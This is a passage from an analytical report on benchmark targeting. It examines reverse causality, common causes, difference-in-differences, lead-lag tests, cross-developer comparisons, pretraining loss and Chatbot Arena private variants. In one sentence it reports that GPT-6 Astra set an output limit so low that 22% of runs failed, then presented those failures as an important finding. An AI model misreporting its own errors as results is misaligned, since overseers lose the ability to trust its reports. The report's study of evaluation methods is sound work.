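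Otherwise, researchers would have to run the neglected benchmarks themselves. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing for 54 benchmarks, or about $5,600 each. At that price, the 160 benchmarks needed to detect a correlation of 0.22 would cost about $900,000. Question-and-answer tests are much cheaper to run than tests of agents, but neglected benchmarks may also need code repairs.

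## Reverse causality and common causes

Suppose a study with hundreds of benchmarks and a reliable proxy for targeting finds that scores rise faster on benchmarks that developers pay more attention to. Targeting might cause the faster progress, but progress can attract attention (*reverse causality*), and a third factor, such as demand for coding tools, can increase both (a *common cause*). Progress can also reduce attention, which could hide a real effect of targeting or make targeting seem to slow progress.

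### Why attention and progress can rise together

Developers probably prefer benchmarks on which they expect to improve. Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes its models much better at long calculations, and then has to assign its engineers to one of two mathematics benchmarks, one that tests calculation and one that tests reading diagrams. It will probably choose the calculation benchmark, because a high score there is within reach. That score then rises faster, but much of the rise would have come from the new method without the engineers' work. Comparing the engineers' hours with the gains in score would therefore overstate the effect of their work, even if the hours were recorded perfectly.

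A breakthrough on a benchmark also brings it citations and headlines. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate in the ImageNet contest from about 26% to about 15%, and researchers across computer vision then adopted both neural networks and ImageNet. Most of ImageNet's citations came afterward, so its citation total is partly a result of the progress a study would be trying to explain. But AlexNet's designers had built it to do well in contests like this one, so causation probably ran in both directions.

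Companies tend to report the results they are proud of, which has a similar effect on launch tables but changes only the record of targeting. A company that leaves a disappointing score out of its announcement may have worked on that benchmark all year. A better proxy for targeting, such as dated purchase records, would fix this problem. It would not fix the case of the engineers who chose the calculations, because there the company's expectations changed the targeting itself.

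Demand for a skill can produce both a benchmark and the work that raises its scores. Many customers pay for coding tools, so companies train models to write code, researchers build coding benchmarks, and readers look for the results. SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the benchmark as part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was already a main component of the framework's "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models. OpenAI was therefore watching this skill before the benchmark existed, and was also selling models to programmers. Its models would probably have become better at fixing bugs without the benchmark, although perhaps more slowly.

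Benchmark authors create another common cause when they choose tasks just beyond what current models can do. The table shows three imaginary benchmarks on which models improve at the same underlying rate, one unit of log-odds a year.

| Benchmark | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too hard | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Just beyond current models | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Nearly solved | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

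The middle benchmark gains 38 points in two years, while the others gain less than two. It will also get the most attention, because it is the only one that clearly distinguishes better models from weaker ones. Attention and points gained would therefore be correlated even if developers didn't target any benchmark. Measuring progress in log-odds removes this correlation here, though in practice scores this close to 0% or 100% are too imprecise for the correction to work well.

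Question selection can also create some apparent progress. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could already answer. This kind of filter keeps some questions that a model got wrong only through bad luck. If a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, removing the ones it gets right leaves about 800, and on a second attempt the same model will get about 160 of those right. A study that used the score at the time of filtering as its baseline would record a rise from 0% to 20% with no improvement in the model.

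### How SWE-bench Verified lost OpenAI's support

Once the best models score about the same on a benchmark, developers have less reason to report scores on it. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too. Scores had risen quickly at first and then more slowly, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark.

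OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem text, so a working fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem text did not specify.

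These faults affect 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. A model that had seen the answers in training could score higher, but the extra points would be little evidence of skill. Progress had therefore removed most of the benchmark's value, which was part of why OpenAI abandoned it. The other reasons were the faults and the leaked answers, which might have led OpenAI to drop the benchmark even if scores had been lower.

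The withdrawal can count as evidence that targeting speeds progress or as evidence against it, depending on the dates a researcher chooses. SWE-bench Verified scores have risen a lot since August 2024, but OpenAI no longer supported the benchmark at the end of that period. If the researcher measures attention in spring 2026, progress would therefore seem faster on this neglected benchmark than on others that had attention. In the last six months before the announcement, the best score rose by only six points and attention was about to fall, so low attention would seem to go with slow progress.

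OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. Developers who switch in this way move their attention from a benchmark with little room for improvement to one with a lot. The new benchmark will then get more attention and show faster progress than the old one, even if no developer works specifically on either.

Comparing progress on SWE-bench Verified before and after the announcement would not reliably show the effect of targeting, because OpenAI announced a change in what it reports and may still use the benchmark internally. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also notes that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for these tests in February 2026, so a jump in its scores after the announcement could come entirely from the new scaffold.

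### A model with two equations

A small model shows how much these problems can distort an estimate. Let Y be a benchmark's progress and A the attention it receives, both measured as differences from the average across benchmarks. Assume for now that attention measures targeting perfectly.

Y = bA + u

A = gY + v

Here b is the effect of targeting on progress, which the researcher wants to know, and g is the effect of progress on attention. The term u covers everything else that affects progress, such as difficulty, and v covers everything else that affects attention, such as a famous author. Assume that u and v are unrelated and that b × g is less than 1, so that attention and progress don't raise each other without limit.

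Substituting each equation into the other gives

Y = (u + bv)/(1 − bg)

A = (v + gu)/(1 − bg)

A researcher who draws the best-fitting line through a plot of progress against attention gets a slope equal to the covariance of A and Y divided by the variance of A. The covariance is (b·var(v) + g·var(u))/(1 − bg)², and the variance is (var(v) + g²·var(u))/(1 − bg)². The denominators cancel, which leaves

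estimated slope = (b·var(v) + g·var(u)) / (var(v) + g²·var(u))

The table gives the result for several values of b and g when u and v each have a variance of 1.

| True effect of targeting (b) | Effect of progress on attention (g) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.24 |

The estimate is right only in the top row, where progress has no effect on attention. In the next row targeting does nothing, but the slope is 0.4 because progress attracts attention. In the last row targeting works, but the slope has the wrong sign because developers lose interest in benchmarks as scores rise. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link across 60 benchmarks, but a real effect and a loss of interest could have cancelled out, as they do in the row with a slope of zero.

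Collecting more benchmarks doesn't solve this, because the data provide only three numbers (the variance of attention, the variance of progress and their covariance), while the model has four unknowns (b, g and the variances of u and v). For example, if b is 0, g is 0.5, and u and v each have a variance of 1, then attention has a variance of 1.25, progress has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Those three numbers would be exactly the same if b were 0.4, g were 0, u had a variance of 0.8 and v had a variance of 1.25.

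Common causes add to the problem by making u and v correlated. If demand for coding raises both and gives them a covariance of 0.4, the slope will again be 0.4 even when b and g are both zero.

In the formula, if b is 0 and g is 0.5, raising the variance of v from 1 to 25 lowers the slope from 0.4 to 0.02, which is close to the true value of 0. To reduce the bias, a researcher therefore needs large differences in attention that have nothing to do with progress.

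### Heavy, light and no targeting

Economists often handle problems like this with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. The groups can start at different levels, as long as they have *parallel trends*, meaning that both would have changed by the same amount without the treatment.

This assumption is enough to estimate the effect of the treatment on the group that received it, but not to compare different doses, because the groups may also respond differently to the same dose (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021, *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*). In the next table's example, all benchmarks would gain 10 points a year without targeting, so parallel trends hold. A researcher would see only the two gains marked as observed and a 10-point gain on some untargeted benchmarks.

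| | Gain with no targeting | Gain with light targeting | Gain with heavy targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that developers targeted lightly | 10 | 15 (observed) | 18 |
| Benchmarks that developers targeted heavily | 10 | 22 | 30 (observed) |

Comparing each group with the untargeted benchmarks correctly shows that light targeting added 5 points to the lightly targeted benchmarks and heavy targeting added 20 to the heavily targeted ones. But subtracting 5 from 20 doesn't give the effect of moving from light to heavy targeting. That move added only 8 points for the heavily targeted benchmarks, and would have added only 3 for the lightly targeted ones. The other 7 points of the 15-point difference arise because light targeting would have raised the heavily targeted group by 12 points, but raised the lightly targeted group by only 5.

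A researcher can interpret the gap between doses as an effect only by assuming *strong parallel trends*. That is, the benchmarks that received a given dose must have gained as much as all the benchmarks would have gained, on average, at that dose. For this to hold, developers would have to choose how hard to work on each benchmark without regard to how much the work raises scores, which seems unlikely. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can grade reliably, and developers know which tasks those are. They will probably put the most work into the benchmarks where it raises scores most, and the estimated effect of extra targeting will then be too high.

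A regression that adjusts for each benchmark and each period does not avoid the problem. Callaway and colleagues also show that its single coefficient can be hard to interpret when the dose (here, the amount of targeting) varies. It is safer to estimate how much targeting raised scores on the benchmarks that received it, compared with no targeting. This again requires benchmarks that developers neglected but whose scores are well recorded.

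### Whether attention comes before progress

A *lead-lag test* uses timing to separate cause from effect. A researcher checks whether attention in one half-year predicts progress in the next, and whether progress in one half-year predicts attention in the next. The first relationship should appear if targeting drives progress, and the second if progress only attracts attention.

As with early launch mentions, attention can still predict later progress without causing it if fast progress tends to continue. In the model's case where b is 0 and g is 0.5, if half of any unusual progress carries over into the next half-year, attention that merely followed the earlier progress will predict the later progress with a slope of 0.2. A researcher can remove this false effect by adjusting for the earlier progress, provided that public scores show it.

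The order of public events often doesn't show whether attention to a benchmark caused progress on it, because developers learn about progress before anyone else. For example, a company's unreleased model might gain 15 points on a benchmark in March because of a general improvement in training. In April the company mentions the benchmark in a blog post, helps pay for its leaderboard and assigns a few people to it. In September it releases the model, and the public score rises by 15 points. In the public record, the attention comes five months before the progress, even though the progress inside the company came first and caused the attention.

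This kind of anticipation can make both halves of the test misleading. Suppose every internal gain becomes public one half-year later, and attention responds to internal gains as strongly as before (g = 0.5). Attention will then predict the next half-year's public progress with a slope of 0.4, even though targeting has no effect. If internal gains in different half-years are unrelated, earlier public progress won't predict attention, so the researcher will find the same pattern that targeting would have produced. Adjusting for earlier public scores won't help, because they don't include the internal gains that attracted the attention.

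*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an internal OpenAI model is well ahead of the company's best public one on a measure of how well models predict text. A longer delay between attention and progress would help only if it exceeded the time that companies hold models back, and by then developers might have changed their priorities. The dates of a company's own test runs would be much better, but outsiders rarely see them. Academics' attention is less likely to reflect results that aren't public yet, because most academics can't test unreleased models, but it is also weaker evidence of what developers are doing.

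### Matching benchmarks by history, domain and difficulty

Researchers can also check whether scores on the benchmarks that later became popular were already rising faster than scores on the others. Later targeting can't explain a difference that came before it. Finding no earlier difference makes the comparison more believable, but hidden progress of the kind just described would not appear in the earlier scores. Many benchmarks get most of their attention within weeks of release, so they have no earlier scores to check unless someone runs older models on them.

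Matching on recent progress can introduce its own error. Some jumps in a score are partly luck, for example when a model happens to suit the benchmark's format. If such a jump attracts attention and developers start targeting the benchmark, progress will probably be slower afterwards because the luck doesn't repeat, and targeting will seem to have failed. Averaging progress over a longer earlier period reduces this error.

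Comparing benchmarks within one domain controls for much of the commercial demand, since demand for better coding models tends to raise scores on all coding benchmarks. But it also removes part of the effect under study, because work on one coding benchmark may raise scores on the others. In the SheetTest example, targeting raised the SheetTest score by 20 points and scores on other spreadsheet tasks by 6. Comparing SheetTest with another spreadsheet benchmark would therefore give an effect of only 14 points. Comparing it with contract tasks would give 26, because the company moved effort away from those tasks and their scores fell. Neither estimate matches the true effect of 20 points, and in real data nobody would know the size of the error.

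Matching benchmarks by difficulty usually means choosing ones with the same starting score. This helps, but two benchmarks that both start at 20% can differ greatly in how much their scores are likely to rise. Models might solve every task on the first about one time in five, but on the second always solve an easy fifth of the tasks and never solve the rest. A small improvement in models would raise the score on the first much more. A researcher could run several earlier models ten times on each task and match benchmarks by the share of tasks that models solve on some runs but not others. This would cost more than using published totals, but it would detect differences between benchmarks with the same starting score.

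These adjustments cover only measured factors, so they can't account for a company's private belief that a benchmark is about to become easier.

### Faster progress on OpenAI's pretraining loss

Researchers can look for a common cause by examining progress on a measure that developers don't advertise. If that progress sped up at the same time as progress on the benchmark, benchmark scores might have risen faster because models were improving generally. OpenAI published such a measure in November 2026.

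Developers begin training a language model with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score these predictions using the *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and a probability of 25% gives 1.39, so lower is better.

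*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to this record of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. In relative terms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

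This loss appears in no launch table and had no public leaderboard, so public attention can't have caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a plausible explanation. In this account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. With its pretraining problems solved, the company could use computing power it had been unable to exploit. None of these causes involves a benchmark, but all of them could raise benchmark scores. If launch mentions and scores both grew faster in 2026, this kind of general improvement would be a serious alternative to targeting as an explanation.

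Pretraining loss is still an imperfect control, mainly because developers work to reduce it. Pretraining adjusts a model to make this kind of error smaller, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Engineers who choose between training methods by comparing losses are hill-climbing. Pretraining loss therefore shows that a measure can improve quickly without publicity, but not what happens without targeting.

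Loss also leaves out much of what makes models better at benchmarks. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved a great deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the improvement that loss leaves out in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's combined index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If a researcher used loss to subtract general progress from a benchmark's gain, roughly half of the general progress might remain and look like an effect of targeting. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to closed models.

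The break in February 2026 also did not show up clearly in benchmark results. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024. According to Techkoll, there is no matching break in METR's own index either. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning, and that gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same. This hypothesis is reasonable, but until the mismatch is explained, nobody can say how many benchmark points to expect from a given fall in loss.

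Some of the acceleration might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports concerns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and that the sample of code was small, though he doubts the overall shape is an artefact. According to Techkoll's description of METR's analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Loss may also become less useful as a control. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and a company close to such a limit would have a reason to keep its reported loss from falling.

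A benchmark that developers probably neglected gives some evidence in the other direction. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setup, which would fit the idea that scores rise faster where developers direct their training. But the restrictions may also prevent newer models from using their main strengths, regardless of what their developers trained them on. Running the same problems with more attempts and with tools would help separate these explanations.

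## Comparing developers on the same benchmarks

Researchers can control for some of these common causes by comparing developers with each other. If demand for coding tools raises every company's coding scores, it can't explain why one company does unusually well on one coding benchmark. Researchers can then check whether each company does better than expected on the benchmarks it targets more heavily than its rivals do.

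### Two developers and two tests

The comparison treats a score as a sum of three parts:

score = developer's general level + benchmark's difficulty + effect × that developer's targeting of that benchmark

The difficulty term is lower for harder benchmarks. Suppose developer P targets Test A but not Test B, and developer Q targets neither.

| | Test A | Test B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 70 (targeted) | 50 | 20 |
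| Developer Q | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Q scored 60 on Test A and 50 on Test B, so Test A is 10 points easier. P also scored 50 on Test B, so the two developers have the same general level, and P's expected score on Test A without targeting it is 60. P scored 70, so the estimated effect of targeting is 10 points, or (70 − 50) − (60 − 50).

P's general level cancels out of this calculation. If P had more computing power and scored five points higher on both tests, the estimate would still be 10. Anything that changes both developers' scores on Test A equally also cancels out. Random error remains, and if each test had 500 questions and the errors in the four scores were independent, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 8.5 points. A real study would therefore need many developers and benchmarks.

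Equal targeting also cancels out, because the method can detect only differences in targeting. If P and Q worked equally hard on Test A, the test would look easier and the estimate would be zero, however much the work had helped. The method will therefore find little in an industry where every company works on the same benchmarks.

The main remaining problem is that developers may target what they are already good at. Perhaps P's researchers have always been strong in the subject of Test A, and P targets the test to advertise that strength. The estimate would then be 10 points even if targeting had no effect. Scores from before P began targeting Test A would help. Suppose P's previous model scored 55 on Test A and 45 on Test B, while Q's scored 50 and 45. P already had a five-point advantage on Test A. If that advantage would have stayed the same without targeting, then targeting accounts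 for the other five points. But a company that is good at something often improves at it faster than its rivals, even without a benchmark.

The unit of measurement can also create a false effect when one developer is stronger overall. Suppose P targets nothing and is one unit of log-odds ahead of Q on every test. Where Q scores 50%, P scores 73%, but where Q scores 90%, P scores only 96%. P's lead is 17 percentage points larger on the harder test, even though it is the same on both tests in log-odds.

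*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a more flexible version of this model. It estimates a capability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, where a steeper slope means that a small gain in capability raises the score more. Researchers can then compare actual scores with predicted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper calls this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. The evidence is weak because the statistical model has no term for targeting, so the gap between actual and predicted scores could reflect anything that suits one company's models to a benchmark.

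### How much benchmarks disagree about models

Developers' different choices of target can matter much only if benchmarks rank models differently. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median of 0.73. (Its page gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15.) The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although the page's notes on method swap those two figures.

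If scores follow a roughly normal distribution, two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.73 will put two randomly chosen models in opposite orders a little under a quarter of the time. Targeting could cause some of these disagreements, but so could chance and real differences in skill.

Scores on different benchmarks are probably less correlated among rival models from the same year. METR's measure of task length covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Epoch AI points out that including models from such different dates raises the correlations. A study of targeting would mostly compare models released within a few months of each other.

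The predictions in the *Rosetta Stone* paper also give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they explain 81% of the variation between models on average. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 9 (20 × √0.19). The unexplained part could easily include an effect like P's 10 points, but differences in targeting could not explain most of the gap between the weakest and strongest models.

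### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used *principal component analysis* to look for patterns in this disagreement. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

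The first component accounted for about half the variation. All its main weights were positive and similar in size, so a model that scores high on it does well on nearly everything tested. The analysis compared each component with components computed from random numbers arranged in the same way. The second component was only borderline significant, and the others were no larger than noise would produce.

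These benchmarks have the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
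| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model gets a high value on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, in which it acts over many steps, and worse at vision and mathematics than expected from its general ability. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named the component "Claudiness".

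One would expect this pattern if Anthropic targeted agentic benchmarks and OpenAI targeted mathematical ones. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic made Claude this way on purpose, and Anthropic's statement that it had optimized somewhat less for competition problems fits that view. But Anthropic might have trained Claude to do office tasks because customers would pay for that, which would have raised its scores on The Agent Company as a side effect. Anthropic might also have had less video to train on.

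The release dates favour a broader explanation for at least one model. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has the second-highest Claudiness, but Anthropic can't have targeted The Agent Company or OSUniverse with it because both came out later. However, many models have no score on many of these benchmarks, and the analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models. If it filled the Claude models' gaps mostly from other Claude models, this would make them look more alike than they are and exaggerate the component.

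New benchmarks can help separate specialised skill from work on particular tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Lee's software engineering index, although it was ahead overall. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 new tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. The model came first overall, but they describe it as bad at software engineering. Developers had little time to target a benchmark released that same month, so OpenAI's relative weakness in this field probably isn't only due to rivals working harder on the older coding tests. Developers could still have practised on similar tasks, especially if any of the 14 data companies that helped make GDPx also supply training data.

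The size of the first component is weaker evidence about targeting than it might seem. Epoch AI offers two explanations for it. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Every gain in the contingent world might come from training aimed at that particular skill, but most of the effect would appear as general capability because all the companies train this way.

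Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Claude's strength at agentic coding did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual and checking whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. People also tend to notice benchmarks on which the top models do badly, so the best-known unusual tests may be a biased sample.

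### Open and closed models on public and private tests

A 2026 analysis compared developers of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. If open-model developers target public benchmarks more heavily than closed-model developers do, the gap on those benchmarks would look smaller than it really is.

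The researchers measured the lag with score thresholds, usually at every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, they counted the months between when a closed model first passed it and when an open model first did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds when it came out on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek R1, an open model, passed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted it once. This left about 110 measurements.

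The method dates each lag by the open model that caught up. It therefore shows the age of the closed models that today's best open models can match, and it leaves out thresholds that no open model has reached yet. On this measure, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since.

At the middle of each range, open models lag closed ones by 9 months on private tests and 5 months on public ones. Taking the difference, 4 months, removes the general gap between open and closed models. The researchers suspect that open models benefit from contamination, hill-climbing on public tests, or both.

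Faulty model hosting could produce the same difference. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to the company that made the model, so they often run open models through other companies that promise not to keep the data. These providers sometimes set a model up badly without anyone noticing, which would make open models look worse on private tests than they are. Researchers could check this fairly cheaply by running public benchmarks through both these providers and the developer's own service. The faults could be the whole explanation only if they lowered open models' scores by about as much as closed models gain in four months.

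The public and private benchmarks also test different subjects. The lag was longest for reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of subject. Lags seem to vary by subject. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report six to seven months on a version of the index for cybersecurity. A fairer comparison would stay within one subject, most obviously mathematics, because the analysis includes both public mathematics tests, such as GSM8K, and FrontierMath, which is private.

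Missing results can make a lag look longer than it is. Suppose a closed model passes 50% in January and an open model could pass in May, but nobody tests it, and the next open model tested passes in September. The lag will appear to be eight months instead of four. The researchers tried to reject such cases, but they had to judge how untested models would have scored. They left most of these judgements to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and overruled it only to accept measurements it had rejected. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. Either problem would affect the comparison only if it were worse on private tests than on public ones. That seems likely for missing results, since only the organiser of a private test can add them.

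Who reported the scores could also matter. Developers themselves reported about 70% of the GSM8K scores and most of the MMLU scores, while a single organisation usually ran each private test. An open-model developer that chose favourable settings would shorten the public lag without improving its model. Among the private tests, OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, and closed-model companies could have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent the questions to those companies' models. If closed developers used those questions to target the tests, that would account for part of the longer private lag.

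Heavier targeting of public tests by open-model developers probably explains some of the four months, because these developers have the opportunity to target the tests and a reason to look close to the leaders. But most of the other explanations would have an effect in the same direction, and nobody has measured the size of those effects. The null result that Akhtar and colleagues got from four private benchmarks doesn't settle the question.

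### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Ordinary work can also provide a comparison test that developers haven't targeted. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get, and attempted each task once without human help.

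The score is the percentage of Epoch AI's requirements for an employee's work that the model's work met. A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or revise the work. The model may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the score also doesn't mean that it is 65% of the way to doing the job. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs it was evaluating returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

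GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65% in October. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a value of 174 on Epoch AI's benchmark index, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it.

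| Models compared | Claude's lead on the benchmark index | Claude's lead on Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | −3 | About 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | About 0 | 17 |

If OpenAI had targeted the benchmarks in the index more than Anthropic had, its models would do worse on untargeted work than their index values suggest, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. OpenAI's index value also rose by about five points between the two versions while its score on Epoch AI's tasks stayed the same. But the index is too imprecise for a five-point rise to be strong evidence, since Epoch AI's published value for GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169 within a few weeks. And if OpenAI's targeting were long-standing, a similar gap should have appeared in October.

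The 17 points could also be partly luck. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 34. Claude models' strength at agentic work might also explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's tasks require using tools and working through many steps, but many of the tests in its index don't.

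The choice of tasks may have slightly affected the comparison in the other direction. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Removing tasks that one company's model has mastered makes that model's lead look smaller, and the company's average can stay at 65% even as its models take over more of the work.

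## Experiments that set the amount of targeting

In an experiment, the researcher decides how much targeting each model gets. This rules out the possibility that companies target the benchmarks they are already good at, which comparing developers can't do. For example, a researcher could make ten copies of a model, train five on tasks like those in a coding benchmark and five on unrelated text, and then test all ten on the benchmark. The copies were equally good at coding beforehand, and customer demand didn't affect which five were trained on it, so if those five score higher, neither earlier progress nor demand can be the reason.

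In the two-equation model, progress affected attention through the equation A = gY + v. In an experiment, the researcher sets the amount of targeting, which replaces that equation, so targeting no longer depends on progress or on the other causes of progress (u). The estimated slope is then b·var(A)/var(A) = b, the true effect of targeting. The estimate still varies by chance, because two training runs with the same settings give slightly different scores. It also applies only to the kinds of model and targeting tested.

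### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses its users' votes to give each model a score that works like a chess rating. A model 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. A developer can target this score by entering many versions of a model and releasing the one that voters like best.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled contests on the Arena from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. Companies could see how each version did and didn't have to publish the results. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

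Picking the best of many scores favours lucky versions as well as good ones. If 27 versions were equally good and the error in each score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated a larger effect but reported its size inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

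LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would imply about 65.

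The researchers also ran a test on the real site, entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. A company that can choose the higher score still benefits from that noise.

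LMArena argues more convincingly that the advantage is temporary, because new votes after a release don't favour the version that was lucky earlier. It estimates that the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and then shrinks towards zero. It also says that any developer may test private versions, that its rules have been public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

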